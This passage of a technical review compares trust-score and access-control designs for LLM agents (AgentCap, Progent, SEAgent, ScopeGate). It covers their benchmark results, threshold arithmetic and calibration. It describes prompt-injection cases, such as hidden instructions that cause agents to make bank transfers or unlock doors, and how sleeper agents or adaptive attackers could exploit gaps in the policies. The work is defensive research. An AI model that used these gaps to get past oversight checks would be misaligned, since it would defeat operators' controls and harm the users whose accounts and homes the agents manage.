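The other difficulty is labelling the sources. Fan and colleagues used software to infer the labels for 20 real tools, and it assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right origin to 77.4% of values. Their system blocked every attack on the three strongest models they tested, but completed only 38.1–46.4% of tasks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's labels by hand, which may explain much of its higher completion rate.

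### Delegated tokens can only shrink

An agent with a token may pass part of its authority to another agent in the same session. The new token must keep the same action and resource. Its lifetime and number of calls cannot exceed those of the parent token, and it must allow fewer further delegations.

For example, a supervisor holding a token for five reads of a customer database within 60 seconds could give a worker two reads within 20 seconds, but not ten reads or permission to edit the records. If the supervisor's token allows two further delegations, the worker's token can allow at most one, so every chain eventually ends. The sample policy permits a delegation depth of three.

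Each agent signs the token it passes on. Before a call, the gateway checks every signature and limit in the chain, from the worker's token back to the original. It also checks whether anyone has revoked a token in the chain, so revoking the supervisor's token disables the worker's as well.

These rules compare each child with its parent, but not the children with each other. Suppose a supervisor has a token for a single transfer and delegates it to three workers. Each worker's token allows one transfer, which is within the parent's limit. The three workers could then make three transfers unless the gateway also keeps a shared count, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not describe.

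Agents may also exchange ordinary messages, but these grant no permissions. If a research agent with no payment permission asks a payments agent to transfer money, the payments agent has to request its own token and pass the seven checks. It might still make the transfer on the research agent's behalf, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. AgentCap uses the payments agent's own permissions, whereas AWS applies the lowest tier in the chain. AgentCap's protection therefore depends on whether the policy labels messages from other agents as untrusted. If it does, an account number that appears only in the research agent's message fails the third check.

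### What one mistaken anomaly costs

Every agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. After each normal outcome, the score t rises by 1% of its remaining distance from 1, and after each anomaly it falls by 30%:

- normal outcome: t becomes t + 0.01 × (1 − t)
- anomaly: t becomes 0.7 × t

Three anomalies in a row therefore reduce the score to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses all write access after the second and goes into the sandbox after the third, when its score falls below 0.3. An anomaly can be an executed action that the surrounding software labels as abnormal or any request that the policy engine refuses.

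Bank transfers stop earlier than this sequence suggests. They require a score of 0.8, which is exactly where a new agent starts, so a single anomaly is enough to block them. The score then has to climb from 0.56 back to 0.8, which means reducing the distance from 1 from 0.44 to 0.20. Each normal outcome multiplies that distance by 0.99, so the number of normal outcomes n must satisfy

0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20

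An agent would need at least 79 tool calls without another anomaly before it could pay a bill again. At five calls per task, that would take 16 tasks.

In AgentCap, a long record protects an agent only a little. An agent with a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.7 after one anomaly and needs 41 normal outcomes to return to 0.8. This is an advantage over DynaTrust, whose printed rule lets an agent with 200 safe verdicts receive dozens of unsafe ones before it is isolated. A sleeper agent can't build up that much protection in AgentCap, but it can make a transfer on its first day because it starts with enough trust to do so.

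Ye and Steinhardt also set the threshold in their reporting system at a new agent's starting reputation, but made recovery much faster. Two valid reports make up for one false report, or six if a false report carries three times the weight.

Mistaken anomalies are especially damaging because refusals count as anomalies. Suppose an honest agent asks to make a transfer before checking the balance. The policy engine refuses, and the agent's score falls to 0.56. The agent checks the balance and asks again. This time the request fails because the score is below 0.8, and that refusal lowers it to about 0.40. Another attempt lowers it to about 0.28, and the agent goes into the sandbox. It loses every permission it had, even though it corrected its one mistake at once and both retries were reasonable.

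An operator could prevent this by not counting refusals that result only from low trust. The system could also tell the agent that retrying is useless, although a persistent agent may retry anyway.

Faster recovery would help too, at the price of more tolerance for an attacker that spaces out its attempts. The following figures follow from the update rule, with the other settings at their defaults:

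| Recovery after each normal outcome | Normal outcomes before transfers resume | Normal outcomes between anomalies that keep an agent out of the sandbox indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the gap | 158 | 41 |
| 1% (default) | 79 | 21 |
| 2% | 40 | 11 |
| 5% | 16 | 4 |

For many jobs, a 5% recovery rate looks better than the default. Three anomalies in a row still put the agent in the sandbox, and the other six checks still apply to an attacker that waits between attempts.

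How hard it is to recover also depends on which outcomes count. If balance checks count as much as payments, a malicious agent can repair its score by checking the balance 79 times, which might take a minute or two, while an honest agent that does only what its tasks require may need days. Weighting outcomes by what was at stake, as Jøsang and Ismail suggested for marketplaces, would make repeated balance checks less effective.

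### Whether an agent can leave the sandbox

An agent that has just entered the sandbox has a score of 0.274, and four normal outcomes would raise that score above 0.3. But the agent may have no way to produce them, because AgentCap has revoked all its tokens and the first of the seven checks rejects any request for a new one. Each rejection counts as another anomaly, so an agent that keeps requesting tokens lowers its score further.

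Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe no procedure for release, and without one, an agent sandboxed by mistake stays sandboxed permanently. An operator could presumably reset the score by hand, but the published rules do not cover who may do this or what they should check first.

*MiniRep* (2026), a design for groups of agents that debate answers to questions, specifies how a suspicious agent can regain influence. The agent has less influence on later answers but can keep proposing them. Its influence recovers only after enough good proposals that the detector does not flag, not just with time. AgentCap could similarly let a sandboxed agent read public files or draft payments for a human to check, since these actions can do little damage and would produce evidence about the agent's trustworthiness.

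### Results on two benchmarks

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the first benchmark, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with hidden instructions planted in the data the agent reads. It originally had 97 tasks and 629 attacked cases, and the version used here has 949. According to *SecOPD* (2026), 560 of these are office tasks and only 144 involve banking, so the overall results provide relatively little evidence about bank transfers.

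The second benchmark is *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024). In its 1,054 cases, the attacker tries to cause direct harm or steal data. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao added 51 cases without an attack to measure clean utility.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap | Change in clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
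| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | −5.9 points |

With AgentCap, GPT-4o completed three fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in the absence of attacks, and GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer. Most operators would accept that loss for such a large fall in attack success. The results on InjecAgent are less favourable, since GPT-4o's utility fell by almost 12 percentage points both with and without attacks.

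The remaining successful attacks on GPT-4o were of three kinds. Some aimed only to change what the agent wrote to the user, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used an argument that the policy did not list as sensitive, and the rest used a source that the policy did not label as untrusted.

GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, with the same gaps, so its rate of zero must be partly due to the model. The model either ignored the attacks that could have exploited those gaps or made requests that failed another check. A different model might score above zero under the same policies.

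Each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 0, which makes its answers nearly repeatable, but GPT-5.4 ran at its default setting, so a second run could give somewhat different results. Such variation matters little for a fall from 33% to zero, but a difference of three or seven tasks could be partly chance.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote the policies knowing what the honest agents would need to do, an advantage that a real deployment may lack. They worked from descriptions of the tools and of the users' tasks, whereas someone writing a policy for a general assistant would have to guess what the tasks will be. They didn't tailor the rules to particular attacks, and they left them unchanged during the tests.

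### The comparison with Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that avoids most of this manual work by having a language model write the rules for each task. If the user asks for a summary of recent emails, for instance, the rules allow reading emails but not sending them. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, software that settles logical questions, then checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones did not. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, and any expansion needs approval. Only 6% of proposed changes on AgentDojo were expansions.

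Progent uses no trust score, and its rules do not loosen when an agent has behaved well. In the original tests with GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. Every expansion of the agent's permissions in those tests was approved automatically, to simulate a careless user. With a human reviewing the rules, the attack success rate fell to zero.

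Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reran Progent and got much worse results than those originally published. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of tasks without an attack and 59.64% under attack, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AgentCap. The researchers also report a lower attack success rate for AgentCap in every comparison, so Progent's rate with GPT-4o must have been above 5.09%, at least five times its published rate.

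Part of the difference in attack success comes from the choice of cases. Shi, He and colleagues left out two travel attacks that try to make the agent prefer one legitimate hotel over another, because an attacker who controls the hotel's description could do the same without a hidden instruction. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao put them back. Shi, He and colleagues also corrected the results of a Slack test that counted blocked calls as successful attacks, and the rerun may not have included this correction.

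Neither change explains why Progent completed fewer tasks when there was no attack. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute this to generated rules that allowed only the values the model had expected and so blocked other legitimate calls. The approval setting, which they do not report, might also matter, since refusing every expansion would leave some agents without the tools they need.

The comparison is between policies that people wrote for each set of tasks and policies that a model wrote on the spot. It suggests that careful manual rules preserve more useful work, but it doesn't suggest that AgentCap's trust score or tokens are the reason.

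### Attackers that adapt

Neither benchmark run used attackers that adjusted to AgentCap. This is a serious omission, because defences that allowed almost no successful attacks on fixed benchmarks have failed once attackers could optimise against them, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. AgentDojo's standard attack is also becoming easier to resist. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding a detector called PIGuard reduced that to zero, but newly generated attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases with the detector in place.

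AgentCap should withstand rewording better than a detector does. Its third check depends on where an account number came from, so a more persuasive instruction does not help if the number still appears only in an untrusted document. Fan and colleagues make this case for their own system but warn that attackers can still exploit mistakes in tracking where values come from. An attacker would look for a source that AgentCap's policy wrongly trusts or an argument that it does not protect. Shi, He and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks on Progent and found that they raised attack success only slightly.

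As with AWS's injection detector, an attacker could trigger the penalty on purpose. If a single email got the agent to attempt three forbidden transfers, AgentCap would put it in the sandbox, and the company's payments would stop until someone intervened. A benchmark that counts only completed attacks would count this as a success for the defence.

### How much the trust score contributed

The score can stop an attack only after something else has detected an anomaly. In the bank transfer, the check on the recipient blocks the first attempt while the score is still 0.8. A lower score may then block later attempts, including some that would pass the other checks. This could help against an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not report how many attacks only the trust check blocked.

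The AgentCap paper also does not explain whether an agent's score carried over from one benchmark case to the next, but it probably did not. Without AgentCap, GPT-4o carried out more than 400 of the 949 attacks on AgentDojo, so the policy engine must have refused many calls. An agent with one continuous score would soon have been in the sandbox and completed almost nothing, but GPT-4o completed about 75% of its tasks. Either the score was reset to 0.8 for each case or the trust rules were inactive. Either way, the benchmarks could not measure how much the score would hinder an honest agent over weeks of work.

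Five smaller scenarios tested other parts of the system separately. AgentCap blocked three malicious calls, nine attempts to misuse delegated authority and two forbidden combinations of permissions, and allowed all legitimate actions. None of the scenarios isolated the trust score.

The only experiment on the score itself varied its settings one at a time, giving 23 configurations. AgentCap put a misbehaving agent in the sandbox after one to ten anomalies, depending on the configuration, and refused no legitimate request. But each trial contained only one legitimate request. That request cannot have been a bank transfer under the sample policy, because two configurations started the agent at a trust score of 0.6 or 0.7, below the 0.8 a transfer requires.

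The request presumably came before the anomalies, since an agent in the sandbox cannot get a token. The experiment therefore left out the case that matters most for false restrictions, in which an honest agent makes a request after a mistaken penalty. Under the update rule, a transfer requested immediately after one anomaly would fail in all 23 configurations, because even the mildest penalty tested, 10%, lowers a new agent's score to 0.72.

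Rerunning the benchmarks with the trust threshold set to zero would show how many attacks the score blocks that the other checks miss. Measuring how much the score hinders honest agents would take a longer test, in which each agent's score carries over across several hundred tasks and some requests fail for innocent reasons.

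## How thresholds are justified and what false restrictions cost

Only three of the six designs, including AgentCap, come with any measurement of how much they hinder honest agents. None derives its thresholds by comparing the loss from wrongly blocking an action with the loss from allowing a harmful one.

| Design | Starting score | What moves the score | Main thresholds | What a bad score restricts | Cost to honest agents |
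|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Trust | None, since each message gets new scores | Signs of six kinds of fault in a message | 0.35–0.95, depending on the fault; removal above 80% flagged over 20 queries | Messages, then membership of the group | Measured: 6.7–9.6% of messages flagged, accuracy down 2.2 points on average, no agent removed in runs without an attack |
| DynaTrust | 1.0 | Verdicts on the agent's instructions to others | 0.3 | All messages | Measured: 2.2% of ordinary tasks flagged, 84.9% completed instead of 85.4% |
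| Microsoft's toolkit | 500 out of 1000 in most documents | Compliance, security, quality of work, inactivity | 400 or 500, then 700 and 900 | File changes, tools, network access, contact with other agents | Not reported |
| AWS's graduated autonomy | Lowest tier | Five dimensions over the last 50 actions | 46, 76 and 96 to move up | Writing, executing, deleting | Not reported |
| Trust-Gated Capability Control | Not stated | Passed and failed checks on five layers | Set by the operator, 0.55 in the simulation | Any capability | Not reported; simulated only for a dishonest agent, which lost access after 3.1 steps |
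| AgentCap | 0.8 | Normal outcomes, anomalies, refusals | 0.8 for bank transfers, 0.3 for the sandbox | Tool calls | Measured for all seven checks together: 2.0–7.2 points fewer tasks completed |

The AgentCap range comes from the November 2026 text by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, which gives losses of 3.9 and 2.0 percentage points on InjecAgent instead of the 11.7 and 5.9 given earlier. The three measurements cannot be ranked against each other, because the agents did different work and the researchers counted different things.

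### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose an agent requests an action that has a probability p of being harmful. Blocking a good action costs B, such as the staff time needed to do the job by hand, and allowing a harmful one loses L. The expected loss from allowing the action is p × L, and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − p) × B. Blocking is therefore cheaper when p × L > (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to

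p > B / (B + L)

If allowing a harmful action is 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the software should block any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. If the trust score is the probability that an action is safe, the minimum score is 0.99.

The following amounts are invented, but they show how far the thresholds for different file operations can lie apart:

| Request | Cost of a wrongful block | Loss if harmful | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
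|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public file | $5 | $1 | 83% |
| Overwrite a report that has a backup | $5 | $20 | 20% |
| Overwrite a report that has no backup | $5 | $2,000 | 0.25% |
| Read the salary table | $5 | $50,000 | 0.01% |

A single threshold for "file access" would be badly wrong for most of these requests. With a backup, the software can accept 80 times as much risk. AWS recommends recording the system's state before each action so that operators can undo mistakes, which reduces the loss from a bad change just as a backup does. Neither measure helps with the salary table, so some reads need a stricter threshold than most changes. Microsoft's calibration guide partly reflects this by listing both sensitive data and write access as typical of agents scoring 700–899.

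The cost of a wrongful block also changes with circumstances, so a fixed threshold will be wrong on some days. If blocking the payroll agent on payday would cost $5,000 in late wages and complaints, the threshold for reading the salary table rises from 0.01% to about 9%.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, recommends the same kind of calculation for a related problem. Their software selects which of two contradictory claims to keep in a memory shared by several agents, and leaves the conflict unresolved if the claims' scores differ by less than 0.05. They suggest setting this margin to minimise the expected loss from wrong overwrites and unresolved cases, following a rule C. K. Chow published in 1970.

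They did not fit the margin this way, but their results show the tradeoff. On a synthetic benchmark of 3,456 cases, always keeping the newest claim produced 777 wrong overwrites. Their software produced 254 but left 1,342 more cases undecided. The extra caution is therefore worthwhile if a wrong overwrite does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as an undecided case, which is probably true of medical records but perhaps not of a shared shopping list.

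### Calibration

The cost rule requires a probability, and a trust score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. A trust score is calibrated if, among all actions that receive a score of 0.99, about 1% turn out to be harmful. None of the six designs comes with evidence that its scores are calibrated.

A-Trust's scores are the closest to probabilities, but its regressions were trained on equal numbers of messages with and without each fault. A logic score of 0.6 therefore means a 60% chance that a message is illogical only if half of all messages are. If 1% are, the odds fall from 1.5:1 to 1.5:99, and the same score means a chance of about 1.5%. An operator can correct for this with a one-line calculation, but needs to know roughly how common the fault is.

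The scores in *Trust-Gated Capability Control* need a different conversion, because a failed check counts three times as much as a passed one. A steady score of 0.55 on one layer corresponds to passing 79% of checks. If every failed check stood for a harmful action, a threshold of 0.55 on that layer would make sense only if allowing a harmful action were less than about four times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one. That ratio is low for a capability the paper describes as high-risk. AgentCap's 0.8 can't be interpreted this way, because every new agent receives that score regardless of how likely the agent is to cause harm.

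To calibrate a trust score, an operator can run the scoring system for a while without letting it block anything, group the agents' actions by score, and count how many in each group were harmful. This becomes harder once the system starts blocking actions, because a blocked action has no outcome to count. People would then have to review a random sample of the blocked actions and judge whether they would have been harmful.

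Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* shows how operators usually receive a threshold. It describes a scanner that rates new tools for risk from 0 to 100. A sample tool with the misspelled name "read_flie" and a hidden instruction in its description scores 85. Microsoft suggests rejecting anything above 30 as an example, and advises operators to adjust this to their threat model and acceptable false-positive rate. The advice is sensible, but operators can follow it only after finding out how many harmless tools score above 30.

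### How much evidence a high threshold takes

Even a calibrated score is uncertain when the record behind it is short. The 95% interval that Jlassi and colleagues use for high-stakes decisions is called a Wilson interval, and its lower end is:

lower bound = [s + z²/2n − z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here s is the share of good outcomes, n is the number of outcomes, and z is 1.96. If every outcome was good, the formula simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). Fifty good outcomes out of fifty therefore support a success rate of about 0.93, not 1.

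| Lower bound needed | Outcomes needed if all are good | Outcomes needed if one is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35 | 53 |
| 0.95 | 73 | 110 |
| 0.99 | 381 | 563 |
| 0.999 | 3,838 | 5,662 |

Combined with the cost rule, the formula limits the potential loss, L, that a clean record can justify risking. After n clean outcomes, L can be at most (n / 3.84) × B, where B is the cost of a wrongful block. AWS computes its score over 50 actions, so a perfect score supports access only to actions for which L is at most 13 times B. That limit might be high enough for a backed-up report, but it is far too low for the salary table.

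Using the lower bound is stricter than minimising expected cost, which uses the best estimate. With Jøsang and Ismail's average, a newcomer reaches 0.99 after 98 clean actions. With the Wilson bound, it needs another 283, and if the newcomer is honest, every refusal in that time is a false restriction. The stricter rule is easier to defend where one mistake could be disastrous.

The calculation also assumes that future actions resemble past ones, which is false for a sleeper agent and may be false after a model update.

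Jlassi and colleagues also keep a separate score for each agent in each domain, much as some designs score skills separately. An agent with an excellent record in coding starts at a neutral 0.5 when it first handles a medical question, and the software never uses an overall average instead. This prevents an agent from using easy successes in one domain to gain influence in another, but an agent working in ten domains would need 3,810 clean outcomes to reach a lower bound of 0.99 in all of them.

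Their scores also drift back towards 0.5 when an agent is inactive, covering half the distance every 30 days. Scores near the top of the scale fall quickly. A perfect score drops below 0.99 after about 21 hours and below 0.95 in less than five days. An operator who combined this decay with a threshold of 0.99 would lock out every agent that was inactive over a weekend.

New agents have no record, but the model each one runs on is also evidence of how risky it is. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports tests in which hidden instructions presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. Twelve low-cost models attempted the action in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. A starting score based on such tests would be better justified than giving every agent 0.5 or 0.8.

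### When most alarms are false

Suppose one agent in 1,000 is compromised, and a test detects 99% of compromised agents but also flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 agents, the test flags 99 of the 100 compromised agents and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged agents, or about 9%, are compromised.

The test is still useful, because a flag raises the chance that an agent is compromised from 0.1% to 9%. If every request from a compromised agent is harmful, blocking flagged agents is worthwhile when a harmful action does more than about ten times the damage of a wrongful block. But permanently removing an uncompromised agent does much more damage than delaying one of its requests, so the same flag may justify a pause but not a removal.

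A second test with the same error rates would raise the chance to about 91% if its errors were independent of the first test's, which is unlikely when the tests are similar.

Published tests can hide how often flags are wrong because they contain so many attacks. Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust with one attack for every five ordinary tasks. At that ratio and the measured error rates, about 89% of its flags would be right. With one attack in every 1,000 tasks, only 4% would be right. At that same rate, if the system isolated agents after any failed check, only 0.6% of isolations would be right.

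The frequency of attacks can also determine which of two filters is better. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) compares A-Trust with a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Averaged over the published results, A-Trust caught 83% of malicious messages and flagged 7.6% of messages in runs without an attack. The perplexity filter caught 56% and flagged 4.3%. If missing a malicious message is as harmful as blocking a legitimate one, A-Trust is the better choice only when more than about 11% of messages are malicious. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, A-Trust is the better choice even when only one message in 830 is malicious.

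### Refusals add up over a task

Agents often make dozens of tool calls to complete one task, so even a low rate of wrongful refusals per call can interrupt a large share of tasks. If wrongful refusals are independent and occur at rate r per call, the probability that a task of n calls has none is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Wrongful refusals per call | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
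| 1% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |

If a gate wrongly refuses 1% of calls, only about 60% of 50-call tasks run uninterrupted. To keep 90% of them uninterrupted, the gate could wrongly refuse no more than about one call in 475. A benchmark of short tasks would therefore understate how much the same gate disrupts an agent that works all day.

An interrupted task can still succeed. AgentCap gives the agent the reason for a refusal, so the agent can look for another permitted way to finish. A-Trust lowered accuracy by much less than the share of messages it flagged, perhaps because the group could often manage without the missing message. To estimate B, operators should measure lost tasks and delays as well as refusals.

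Penalties to the trust score add to this cost. Suppose AgentCap wrongly treats 1% of an honest agent's calls as anomalies. With its 1% gains and 30% penalties, the score balances at

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.3) ≈ 0.77

The agent's long-run average is therefore below the 0.8 it needs for a bank transfer, even before counting the penalties for the refusals that follow. After one such penalty, a new agent has only a 45% chance of completing the 79 normal calls it needs to recover before it receives another.

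### Human approval, redaction and read-only access

Requiring human approval often costs less than blocking an action when a score is doubtful, and the cost rule can show when this is so. Suppose a harmful action costs 99 times as much as a wrongful block, and a review costs a tenth as much as a wrongful block. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, review is the cheapest option whenever the chance of harm is between 0.1% and 90%, so the software would rarely need to block an action without asking a person.

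Real reviewers make mistakes. If they miss one harmful action in ten, the upper limit drops from 90% to about 8%, and above that blocking is the better choice. In the example with one compromised agent in 1,000, a reviewer would see ten honest agents for every compromised one, which encourages the reflexive approval that AWS warns about.

The scope of an approval also matters. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system where each permission can be set to allow, ask or deny. When a person approves one exact action, the agent receives a permission that works once, and a text reply or click never becomes a general permission. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, an access control system that also lets users choose "always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception. This saves time when the pattern is harmless,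 but a careless click could permanently allow a dangerous one.

Redaction removes confidential details and lets the rest through. AWS offers a filter that masks sensitive information regardless of the agent's tier. The project manager who needs a budget figure can work from the total, so masking names and individual salaries does no harm. The same masking would prevent an agent from paying each employee, and redaction does not stop an agent from deleting files.

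Read-only access, by contrast, prevents destructive changes but allows leaks if the agent can read confidential data and communicate with others. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* criticises frameworks that treat an agent that can write with approval the same as one that can only read but does so unsupervised. It proposes rating what an agent may do with data separately from how independently it may act. For salary data, the agent that needs approval for everything may well be safer, even though it has more permissions.

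| Response | Where it works well | What it leaves open | Cost to an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Payments and irreversible changes | Reviewers' mistakes | Waiting time |
| Redaction | Confidential reads and messages | Destructive changes | Tasks that need the hidden details fail |
| Read-only access | Destructive changes | Leaks of anything the agent can read | Every task that involves writing stops |

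An operator could assign these responses to different score ranges, but the choice should also depend on the action. If an agent seems likely to leak salaries, restricting it to read-only access would not reduce that risk.

### Whether a good score should grant access

Designers disagree about whether a good trust score should ever unlock new permissions. In AWS's and Microsoft's designs, it does. In A-Trust and DynaTrust, agents start as full members of the group and lose their place if their score is bad. AgentCap's sample banking policy works much the same way. Its highest threshold equals the starting score, so a good record can only restore permissions an agent has lost.

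AWS argues that without earned permissions, most teams choose between full access and read-only access. Full access is risky because agents fail unpredictably, while read-only access leaves most of their abilities unused. Basing access on an agent's record of good work is an attractive compromise, similar to how employers treat new staff.

The objection to letting agents earn permissions through their scores is that an attacker can earn them too. In the experiment by Abedini and colleagues, a good record made the attacker far more successful. If a score can only withdraw permissions, a sleeper agent that behaves well just keeps the permissions it already had.

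Earned access is also harder to justify where the stakes are high, because it requires so much evidence. An agent would need 3,838 clean outcomes before the Wilson bound supported allowing an action whose potential loss is 999 times the loss from a wrongful block. Few agents will do that much comparable work before someone changes their model or instructions. For low-stakes, reversible actions, 35 or 73 clean outcomes may be enough, and a mistake does little damage. Granting access by score therefore seems reasonable for editing backed-up files, but not for bank transfers or salary records.

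If a score can't justify access to those, something else has to, and the main candidate is a set of fixed rules.

### Access control without scores

SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces rules that the agents cannot change. Ji and colleagues give every tool five labels:

- the object it acts on (local, external or physical)
- the action (read, write or execute)
- its sensitivity (low, moderate or high)
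- the integrity of its output (trusted or unfiltered)
- the privacy of its output (general or personal)

Agents and databases also get labels. While the agents work on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of which agents, tools and databases have passed information to each other. It checks each new tool call against rules about paths through the graph. One rule forbids a moderately or highly sensitive change if unfiltered information from an external tool has reached the agent making it.

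Ji and colleagues demonstrate this with a smart home. A user installs a search agent from an outside source, and hidden instructions in it cause it to ask the other agents to unlock the front door. The trusted agent that controls the locks does so. SEAgent blocks the request because its graph contains a path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool. AWS's rule about the lowest tier in a delegation chain would have a similar effect, but SEAgent needs no record of past behaviour.

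On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to zero. No attacks succeeded on InjecAgent either, including a version with instructions planted in a database. Ji and colleagues measured false restrictions on API-Bank, a separate set of ordinary tasks. SEAgent wrongly flagged none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.1% of those that needed three or more. IsolateGPT, which has a language model plan the permitted tools, wrongly flagged 5.3–18.3%.

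SEAgent had a mixed effect on completed work. It raised the share of correct tool calls from 70.3% to 74.7% on one-tool tasks, but lowered it from 79.3% to 71.3% on two-tool tasks. When Ji and colleagues kept the original conversations and used SEAgent's memory system, the average was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for an unprotected agent. They also ran tests with several agents, but left out the labels and rules, so those tests don't measure false restrictions in a team.

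The rate of 5.1% comes from only two tasks. In both, an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid this. That would be risky because anyone can edit Wikipedia, and a hidden instruction there could then lead to a sensitive action. Fixed rules also produce false restrictions, and loosening a label to remove them can allow attacks.

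SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids. Mellafe Zuvic instead argues for denying actions by default and checking the details of every call, so that an agent allowed to use a refund tool cannot automatically refund any amount to any account. Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that all of them let developers limit which tools an agent sees, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorised.

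Mellafe Zuvic's own system, ScopeGate, allows a call only if the tool and any restricted values are on approved lists, any payment is within a limit, and, where the policy requires one, a key prevents the same action from running twice. Suppose a hidden instruction causes an agent to try to change a shop's payout account. The call has the right format, but the attacker's account is not on the approved list, so ScopeGate refuses it regardless of the agent's past behaviour.

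ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was told the reason for each refusal and could adjust. It wrongly refused nothing in ten ordinary tests, but this is little evidence because, by the Wilson formula, it is compatible with a true wrongful-refusal rate of up to 28%. The prepared attempts exposed a bug in an early version, which accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number" because the comparison with the limit failed.

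*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies fixed rules to delegation with about 160 lines of Python. Software outside the model checks a signed token before each call, and an agent passing the token on can only narrow what it permits. The software blocked all four tested threats, including a stolen token and a compromised sub-agent, all of which the default set-up allowed. AgentCap adds a score to fixed rules, but according to the November text it only matched the attack success rate of Progent, which doesn't use a score.

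### An agent that gets worse within its permissions

Fixed rules cannot catch an agent that does its permitted work badly, such as one that deletes the wrong support tickets. AWS notes that an accurate agent may start making things up the next day, after a change to its prompt or model. SEAgent would not respond to this, because its labels cannot change while the system runs. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed what a task needs only when an attacker prompts them to.

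A record of outcomes can catch this kind of decline. Suppose an agent normally closes 1% of tickets wrongly, and an update raises that to 10%. A rule withdraws the agent's permission after four mistakes in 50 tickets. If mistakes are independent, the rule has a 75% chance of catching the worse agent in its first 50 tickets. An agent with the original 1% error rate would lose its permission in about one of every 600 batches of 50 tickets.

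The rule takes effect only after someone has noticed several mistakes. That is acceptable for wrongly closed tickets, which staff can reopen, but not for wiped databases, which fixed limits have to guard against from the start.

Operators can combine fixed rules with a trust score by having the rules set the most an agent may ever do and allowing the score only to lower that limit. *Agent libOS* already has a suitable structure, in which even a broad permission cannot exceed the narrower limit set for a task and an explicit refusal overrides any permission. Ji and colleagues suggest that future versions of SEAgent could update labels from an agent's history, but they value fixed labels for being predictable and easy to audit. Much of that benefit would remain if history could only tighten a label, since an auditor could still determine in advance the worst that any agent could do.
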